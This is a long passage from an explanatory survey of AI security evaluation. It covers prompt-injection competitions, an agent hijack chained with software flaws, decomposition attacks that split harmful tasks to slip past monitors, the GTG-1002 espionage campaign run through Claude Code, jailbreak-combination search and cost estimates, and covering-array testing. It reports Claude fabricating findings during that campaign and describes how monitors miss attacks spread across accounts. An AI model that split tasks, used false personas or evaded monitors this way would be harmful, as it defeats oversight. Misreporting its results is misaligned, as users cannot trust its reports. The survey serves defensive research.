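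Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single planted message, because the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually have less information. But the rates also include every failed attempt by people of varying skill, so a polished attack can do much better than average. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

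The most robust model is therefore a useful target for evaluators, since attacks that beat it are likely to reveal weaknesses in other models. CAISI also stresses in its account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that more capable models weren't uniformly safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and models' scores on a difficult science test, and with so few models it could have been chance. Employees of several companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were among Dziemian's co-authors.

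The competition used simulated tools and prepared conversations, and each attacker controlled one piece of text. It could show whether a model would follow a planted instruction, but not how that instruction might affect the rest of a real product.

### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a team that included specialists in conventional cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found.

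The team discovered two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could use during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. But CAISI at first concluded that the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit.

After further analysis, the team found a way past those protections by combining the software flaws with an agent hijack. The attack also bypassed several AI-based safeguards and worked about half the time. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team had used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws.

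A conventional security review might have given both flaws a low priority because an outsider couldn't reach them. A standard hijacking test might have shown only that the agent sometimes followed planted instructions. Both findings would have been correct, but neither would have included the worst consequence, which was that an attacker could use planted instructions to reach the flaws and do much more damage than with the hijack alone.

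OpenAI doesn't say how many trials are behind the 50%, so the figure is best read as evidence that the attack worked often enough to matter. The attack came from experts with early access to the product, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used it against real customers. The quick fix blocked this attack but didn't solve the general problem of agents following planted instructions, which OpenAI wrote in December 2025 was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

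### Is the model at fault, or the software around it?

A model developer could reasonably object that someone else is responsible for many of these failures. The two flaws in ChatGPT agent were in conventional software, and refusal training would not have removed them. The shop owner chose to give one assistant access to both the mail and the price list. Blaming the model for either failure could lead the developer to retrain it when changing the software would work better.

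Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested how much the surrounding software affects a model's safety. They put four GPT models into five harnesses designed for scientific research and gave them 50 harmful chemistry requests. A request counted as successful if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to the model's success rate without a harness, when the requests used no jailbreak.

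| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

The GPT-5.2 column supports the objection, because one harness adds nothing and another adds 70 points to the same model. The bottom row supports the opposite view, because the increase from a single harness ranges from 70 points to zero depending on the model. An evaluator therefore can't measure the danger of the model and the harness separately and add the two together.

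GPT-6-Luna did well in the last column, but plain requests were the easiest test. The researchers also used an adaptive attack, which rewrote each request based on the model's reply. It worked on 2% of requests to GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model was inside a harness. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. For GPT-5.2, the attack worked on 56% of requests without a harness. One harness lowered that rate by 20 points and two raised it by 20.

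These figures are rough. With 50 requests, each one shifts the result by two percentage points, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once. All three judges were versions of the same model, and no chemist checked whether the answers were correct. Lee, Sriram and Erichson also don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. Still, the largest differences are far too big to come from a few misjudged answers.

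A customer whose data leaks is harmed whether the fault lies in the model or in the rest of the product, but whoever repairs the system needs to know which. Evaluators therefore test the whole product to see what can happen to its users, then test the model alone to help locate the cause. If the model fails both tests, the weakness was probably already in the model. If it fails only inside the product, the developer needs to examine the instructions, tools and permissions, as well as the model's training for such settings.

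Testing the whole product can also show that it is safer than the model alone, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 did. ChatGPT agent scored 67% for resisting data theft when OpenAI tested it without most of its protections, such as filters and requests for the user's confirmation. CAISI attacked the product with its protections in place and still got past them.

However, the result of testing a whole product applies only to the version tested. A shop that adds a tool or rewrites the assistant's instructions has changed the system, even if the model stays the same. Lee, Sriram and Erichson recommend repeating safety tests after any such change, as developers already do to check whether an agent has become more capable. Retesting is expensive for a large company and may be unrealistic for a small shop, which has to rely mostly on its supplier's tests and on giving the assistant few permissions.

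Evaluators increasingly test models in the form people use. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from Scale AI, recommends testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, then having security experts judge what it built. In Scale AI's own single-message tests, the two best closed models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of 1,849 requests. Scores that low make it hard to tell good models apart, and they don't measure what the same models would do with a terminal.

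Gray Swan's competition has also become a recurring event, with rounds as recent as August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate three-week contest that now offers prizes for prompt injections that work against production agent harnesses, the software that customers use.

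## Can a harmful task get through as steps that each look harmless?

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant what an order number looks like, which refunds it can approve without a receipt, and how soon the money arrives. These are ordinary questions that the assistant should answer, but together the answers could help the customer claim a refund on a kettle they never bought. Researchers call this decomposition. An attacker divides a harmful task into parts that a safeguard would allow, then combines the results.

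A better filter could catch a request for the discount code in Welsh, but with decomposition a filter can judge every message correctly and the fraud still goes ahead. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition of a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to q_k by two conditions:

q₁ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The requests together are enough to achieve the goal, but no single one is.

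Which safeguard could detect a divided task depends on where the parts are. If they are all in one conversation, its history contains everything a monitor needs. If an agent carries them out as a series of tool calls, the log of its run does too. A monitor can connect parts in separate sessions only through the account's history, and parts in separate accounts only by comparing different customers' activity. If the attacker uses models from several companies, no company has all the parts.

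### Combining two models that are each safe

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested the last of these arrangements. They reasoned that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part, which a leading model can do, and an easy but harmful part, which it refuses. A weaker open model can't manage the difficult part but will do the harmful one.

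One experiment tested whether an attacker could get working programs with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker model then added it. With Llama 2 70B as the weaker model, this worked in 43% of the 300 cases. Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases when asked for everything at once and in 3% when it did both steps itself. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Splitting the task hardly helped a single model, so most of the gain came from combining the two models.

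Writing secure code is what a developer would want Claude to do, so its safeguards hadn't failed. How much the attacker gained depended on the weaker model. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25% of cases alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus, but it did no better with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku than alone. GPT-4 judged the programs, and no security expert checked them.

### Do current models still miss split tasks?

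In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested newer models as agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage and staff chat. They wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying an audit record. Each agent received every task whole, and then split into an average of six separate instructions, with the conversation cleared after each one. The table shows the share of tasks each model refused and the share it fully completed. A split task counts as refused if the model declined any of its steps.

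| Model | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open) | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Three safety filters that saw one step at a time passed about 97% of the steps as harmless. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the tasks split into steps than smaller models from the same families did, but refusals accounted for only 26% and 32% of their failures, respectively. In the other failures, they attempted the task and made mistakes.

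These rates don't show what share of all harmful tasks an attacker could split, because Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible. Some steps looked harmless only because the harmful details were in a file that the instruction referred to. A safeguard that also read the file could have found them. Splitting a task can also make it easier, as well as hiding its purpose. Qwen3-Coder refused few of the whole tasks, yet it completed twice as many when it received them in steps.

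Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, studied harmful goals split into questions asked in unconnected sessions. In one of their examples, someone planning to sell fake concert tickets might ask separately about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale sites. They had a model turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions without any refusal, partly refused 19% and refused 2% outright.

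A partial refusal can still give an attacker usable material, even though it is often a sensible response to an ambiguous question. Liao and colleagues also found that, within two families of open models, the larger models' answers tended to be more useful once recombined. Language models judged the usefulness, so this is weak evidence about real harm. But it fits the idea that a model that answers harmless questions better also supplies better parts for a harmful task.

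### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The company calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

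The attackers had built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic says each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers combined this with a false identity, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Splitting the work hid its overall purpose, and the false identity gave an innocent reason for tasks that might look suspicious even alone, such as testing passwords. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key", but it reports no comparison showing how well either technique would have worked without the other.

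Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Monitoring of activity over time eventually detected the campaign, which checks on individual tasks had missed, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. This information comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and covers only what they did through Claude.

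### Can a monitor put the parts back together?

A harmful task can often get through this way within one conversation. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen and colleagues proposed a monitor that processes the whole conversation again at each new message and assesses the requests together. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups, including a version of this one, on about 6,200 simulated agent conversations. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions separated attacks split into steps from harmless work well, with an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

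They were much worse at identifying when the harm occurred. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first alarm as well timed only if it fell within a window

W = [E, O]

where E is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and O is the action that completes the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 is useless because nobody can recall the passwords. An alarm at message 1 would prevent the theft, but the agent has done nothing wrong yet, so the monitor must be reacting to something else. Poor timing therefore doesn't always mean that the attack succeeds. It does mean that a good AUC can hide alarms that come too late or for the wrong reason.

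A monitor working across sessions first has to find the relevant messages. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) kept each user's most suspicious messages and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. But false positives rose sharply when attackers mixed in many harmless questions. *Magnet* (2026) takes a related approach, looking for the capabilities a user has accumulated over several sessions, but it examined only two harmful goals.

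An attacker with several accounts can avoid a monitor that follows one user at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this with security exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught almost every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

Their alternative groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly blocked something in 1.5% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The improvement is useful, but the system still wrongly interrupts about three conversations for every two harmful ones in the traffic. Its advantage was also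 smaller than with ten harmless conversations per harmful one, and the ratio may be far higher in real services.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that there is a limit to what any such monitor can do. Suppose three new accounts each ask the shop's assistant one of the refund questions. The shop's records would be identical whether the messages came from three honest customers or one fraudster, so no analysis of those records can tell the two cases apart.

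The service can still block some of these requests at random, at the expense of honest customers. If the attacker gets one try at each part and honest requests for the same parts look identical, the lowest attack success rate that any defence can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the number of honest requests the service is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the researchers' data, D was 17.5% of the honest requests for the same functions. A service willing to block only 1% of them could therefore reduce attack success to about 94% at best.

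Defence is easier if honest requests come from long-standing accounts and attacks come from new ones. An ideal defence could then stop every one-try attack while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests. But if the service will block no more than 1% of honest requests, at least 37% of attacks succeed with two tries and at least 92% with sixteen. In experiments on types of task that were new to the defences, every defence that stayed within the false-positive limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first try and all of them by the second.

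Sun and colleagues also tried a version of the method that groups activity across accounts, and it stopped nothing. This result is compatible with that of Brown and colleagues' 2026 study because the two studies used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web sessions, whereas Sun and colleagues used harmless requests for the same functions the attacker needed. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common such lookalike requests are in real traffic. The limit also applies only to evidence from the requests themselves, so a service that can verify who its customers are may do better.

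### Weren't the parts freely available anyway?

If every part is harmless, an attacker could perhaps get it from a search engine or an open model, and the protected model would have added nothing. Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark measures this directly. It defines uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the protected model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes alone.

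The researchers accept the objection for most older safety tests, because they found that an attacker could largely solve those tests with web searches or an unprotected open model. They therefore looked for harder questions. From 4,800 generated candidates, they kept 50 biology questions that capable models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 refused when asked directly, scoring 1%, and scored no more than 19% under four kinds of jailbreak. With decomposition, it scored between 45% and 51%.

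The rise from 1% overstates the uplift, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model could guess. If each had the usual four options, guessing would score 25%, which leaves a still substantial uplift of about 20 to 26 percentage points. But the questions were filtered for difficulty using weak models, not people with a search engine, and choosing the right answer doesn't show that someone could carry out an attack.

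The result also depends on which weak model the evaluator chooses. Kothamasu and colleagues gave their 253 whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. This shows the tasks were difficult, but a real attacker could use a much better open model and split the tasks for that model too. In the table above, GLM-5.3, an open model, completed 53% of the split tasks, more than either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with enough hardware can run it without a company monitoring their use. On these tasks, the two closed models seem to have given an attacker no extra help, even though their safeguards missed most of the steps.

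The protected model helps an attacker most where it is much more capable than open-weight models, and that lead may not last long. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap in cybersecurity at about four months, which the institute sees as time for defenders to prepare.

Dividing the task seems to require little skill. In the 2025 benchmark, a small model that couldn't answer the biology questions could still break them into parts. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 study, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises on its own, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that didn't know the overall goal.

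It may be harder to tell whether the result is right. The software in that study included a tool that checked whether each exercise had been solved, and Kothamasu and colleagues described the company's systems to the model that split their tasks. An attacker facing a real target is given neither. Even GTG-1002, a well-resourced, professional group, had to work out which of the passwords Claude reported were real.

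## How do evaluators search combinations too numerous to test?

An attacker can also combine task splitting with a translation, a false identity or a long conversation, and each added technique multiplies the number of possible attacks. If the shop's engineer lists 20 changes to a customer's request, each of which can be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. At one per second, testing them all would take about 12 days for one forbidden request to one version of the assistant. Evaluators therefore test a sample, and how they choose it determines what they can conclude, especially when none of the sampled attacks works.

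### Sorting 67 techniques by role

FAR.AI faced this problem when it built its public ranking in July 2026. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, sorts 67 techniques by the part each plays in an attack:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own.
- 21 augmentations add something around the request, such as a persona or a claim of authority.
- 17 transformations change the request's form, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
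- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the tester sends after the model's first reply.

In the shop, the story about a cashier would be a core strategy, the customer's claim to be a manager would be an augmentation, the switch to Welsh would be a transformation, and "Could you be more specific?" would be a follow-up. FAR.AI took most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but adapted them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

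Each combination has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. FAR.AI puts the number of valid combinations at more than 100 million, mostly because there are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) ways to include or omit the augmentations. Trying every combination on its 360 harmful requests and four models would take at least 144 billion prompts.

FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. Both sets were spread evenly over the core strategies. The red-teamer added personas, encodings and follow-ups that had worked well in the past. Only the random sample can be used to estimate what share of all the combinations work, but the red-teamer's choices are closer to how a practised attacker would search.

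### Three rounds of screening

Running even 1,500 combinations in full would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so FAR.AI dropped the weak ones early. Its requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half stated a harmful aim openly.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
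|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

FAR.AI decided whether each combination advanced separately for each model and domain, so an attack could advance against Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry but drop out in biology. FAR.AI called an attack universal for a domain if the attack passed the third stage, which required success on at least 75% of the requests. The first stage took 240,000 prompts, about a ninth of the full number.

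Screening on eight requests loses few strong attacks. If each request is an independent trial, an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, compared with about 0.5% for one that works 10% of the time.

The judges probably missed more. For an attack to count as a success, three automated judges had to agree that the answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judges had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judges to record a 75% success rate.

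In biology, the judges missed a third of the real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fall short of the threshold. An even spread is unlikely, and FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

### What random and expert choices found

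The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain and how much FAR.AI spent on the random search for each one it found.

| Model | Of 1,000 random | Of 500 expert-chosen | Cost per random find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

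If the random sample is representative, more than 6 million of the valid combinations would be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. A developer couldn't patch that many one at a time.

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also worked in three or more domains more often, while the random combinations that succeeded tended to work in only one. The expert favoured techniques that also raised success rates in the random sample, and left out several that had little effect or lowered them. But one person chose all 500 of the expert combinations, so the result doesn't show how well other experts would do.

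The expert mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random search. FAR.AI paired each of the two vulnerable models with each of the five domains, then ranked the ten pairs by average success rate, once for each method. The two rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical). FAR.AI concludes that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found.

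This helps an evaluator who can't hire an expert, because a random sample may show where a model is weak even though it understates how weak. But the correlation compares domains, not techniques, and it comes from only two models. The expert also had to build every attack from the same 67 techniques, and someone free to invent new ones might have found weaknesses elsewhere.

The weak areas may partly reflect where companies have placed their filters. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests without any technique, each of the four services blocked 81% to 100% of them before the model wrote anything. Google's service blocked almost none of the plain requests in the other four domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology against Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, although the judges' high miss rate in biology could have contributed.

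But blocking requests in advance can't be the whole explanation. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request, while GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked at most 11% of those about chemicals or explosives, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. GPT-5.6 Sol's later safeguards, or the model's own refusals, must have stopped the attacks that got past the first check.

A newer version of a model doesn't always improve in every area. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many against Grok 4.5 as before, or more.

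### Did combining the techniques matter?

FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without any technique. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. The techniques therefore made a very large difference to the two vulnerable models.

But *AI Security Leaderboard* doesn't give results for each technique alone, so some of the 63 random jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 might have succeeded with most of their parts removed.

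FAR.AI calculated how much each technique changed the average success rate by comparing the random combinations that included it with those that didn't. This is a good way to find techniques that help in general. But it averages over everything else in the combination, so it can't distinguish two techniques that work only together from two that each help a little whatever they are combined with. Evaluators can establish an interaction effect only by testing the techniques separately as well as together.

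Sometimes a single technique is enough to bypass a model's safeguards. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in FAR.AI's November 2026 tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, one fixed technique raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. An evaluator who searched only for elaborate combinations could miss such a simple weakness.

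### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

FAR.AI calculated the costs of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying back gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and some of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one:

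expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per distinct success

The last term rises when the known successes resemble each other. Ten near-copies of a jailbreak give a searcher little more than one chance of finding one, rather than the ten separate chances that unrelated jailbreaks would give.

Screening keeps the middle term low. On average, the attacker makes

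K₁ + s(K − K₁)

attempts per combination, where K₁ is the number of screening attempts, K is the number needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, and s is the share of combinations that pass the screen. FAR.AI set K₁ at 8 and K at 103, a sample large enough to separate a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. If a tenth of combinations passed the screen, the attacker would average 17.5 attempts on each one instead of 103.

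Finding a universal jailbreak for a single domain with this method would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the search found none. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay about five to eleven times as much.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimates a cost of $24 based on the simple average, but $206 for an attacker who wants one distinct, confirmed jailbreak. When FAR.AI varied its modeling assumptions, the order of the four models never changed, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any of the prices.

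These estimates cover only the use of the model by someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building the toolkit and the loss of accounts that a provider might ban. An attacker with less preparation would have higher costs, and one with the expert's knowledge would probably need fewer attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute has instead measured how long experts take to break a system's safeguards. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, that the institute's specialists eventually succeeded against every system they tested, taking between 10 minutes and 7 hours depending on the system. Time is a better measure of difficulty when people do the searching, but it depends on who they are and what they already know about the system.

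Neither measure shows how much damage a jailbreak could do. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. It argues that this omission matters less as models improve, citing research that found jailbroken frontier models keep most of their abilities. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading individual jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to the severity scores that security teams give software flaws. FAR.AI's results provide substantial evidence about how widely its jailbreaks work and how easily someone could find them, but much less about what an attacker could achieve with the answers.

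### What does a result of zero show?

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists among the combinations it studied. Since FAR.AI found none, it based the estimate on a statistical limit on how common such jailbreaks could be.

Suppose a share f of all valid combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is

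(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰

If 0.3% of the combinations worked, the random search would have had about a 5% chance of finding none of them. The search therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.3% work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws. With 100 million combinations, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

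Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million random draws, so the first screening stage alone would need 120 million prompts for each model.

The price of $14,000 comes from this limit, so it mainly reflects how far FAR.AI searched. FAR.AI gives the same lower bound, $14,200, for every model and domain where it found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it had tested more combinations without success, the bound would have risen even with the same safeguards. The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

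The calculation excludes the expert's 500 failures because they aren't random draws, but they are still evidence, perhaps stronger than the 1,000 random failures. Against the two vulnerable models, the expert's choices were far more likely to work than random ones. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been similarly weak, the expert would probably have found a combination that worked. However, the 0.3% limit assumes that the judges would have recognised a universal jailbreak. They tend to miss real successes, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

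FAR.AI first screened the two models with no failures at a medium level of reasoning, and ran the other two models at their highest level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so these settings didn't especially favour the models with no failures.

A more important restriction is the kind of attack FAR.AI tested. It sent each combination as one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and gave the models no tools. It left out adaptive attacks because running a new search against each model would have been too expensive at this scale, but it notes that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. For instance, attacks that CAISI's team designed for one agent did far better than standard ones. Artificial Analysis has also left more sophisticated techniques for later versions of its safety index.

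The UK AI Security Institute repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 tries. The institute had inside information and could change its approach as it learned, which helps explain the difference. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that known techniques, combined without feedback, rarely get past these safeguards, but weak evidence about how a skilled attacker who keeps adjusting would do.

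The results also describe models from July 2026. The next month, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, reported a similar contrast, with Claude Fable 5 entering F5's security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has since placed a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third. F5 uses a different test, so this doesn't measure the change since FAR.AI's study, but the newer model's rank is a good reason not to apply the Grok 4.5 figures to its successors.

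A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give harmful help. An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would fall short of FAR.AI's threshold but could be dangerous. Gray Swan's rate of 1.4% per attempt for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could occur in a model with no universal jailbreak.

### Covering every pair of settings

A random sample can miss a particular pair of techniques. Software testers avoid this problem by using a covering array, a set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. For example, a shopping website might fail only when a customer uses one particular browser with one particular payment method. Testers can't try every combination of browser, payment method, delivery option and language, but a covering array would still include the pair that causes the failure.

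Suppose the shop's engineer wants to vary four things about a request for the discount code. There are 16 combinations, but five tests include every pair:

| Test | Language | Form | Timing | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Plain question | First message | Off |
| 2 | Welsh | Story | After a refusal | Off |
| 3 | Welsh | Story | First message | On |
| 4 | Welsh | Plain question | After a refusal | On |
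| 5 | English | Story | After a refusal | On |

Any two columns together contain all four possible pairings. For language and form, test 1 uses a plain question in English, test 4 a plain question in Welsh, test 5 a story in English, and tests 2 and 3 a story in Welsh.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty settings with five values each have about 95 trillion combinations, but 45 tests can include every pair of values from different settings, according to the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing*.

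Testing pairs of settings is sensible for ordinary software because few faults depend on more than two. *Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the engineering association IEEE, says that studies at the US standards institute NIST between 1999 and 2004 traced most software faults to one, two or at most three interacting settings. To find more elusive failures, testers can cover every group of three or more settings, and *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes tools that make this practical.

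The same approach would suit FAR.AI's search in some respects. Each attack pairs one of 23 core strategies with one of 17 transformations or none, which gives 414 pairings. A covering array would therefore need at least 414 tests, and perhaps not many more, while FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random. If the 17 transformations and the option of none were all equally likely in that sample, it would have missed about 8% of the pairings by chance. Each attack can also have one of six follow-ups or none, so covering every three-way combination would take at least 2,898 tests. These minimums assume that every combination is valid.

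However, jailbreaks differ from software faults in ways that weaken the guarantee. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, contrasts software tests, which pass or fail, with traditional experiments, which measure a quantity that interactions raise or lower. Tests of language models have features of both. Each attempt succeeds or fails, but a model can refuse a message once and answer it the next time, so evaluators need to measure a success rate. Testing a pair once gives little information about its rate, so the engineer would have to run each of the five tests many times.

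Techniques can also cancel each other out. In the table, both tests of the Welsh story include another change. Test 2 sends the story after a refusal, and test 3 sends it with the tools on. If the refusal makes the assistant more likely to refuse again and the tools trigger an extra check, neither test will reveal the code, even if the Welsh story alone would have. This is a realistic concern, because some techniques in FAR.AI's random sample lowered the average success rate.

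When a test succeeds, the engineer won't know which pair of changes was responsible, or whether one change would have been enough, because none of the five tests makes only one change. A covering array is therefore best used as a quick first search, followed by tests that remove one change at a time from each successful attack.

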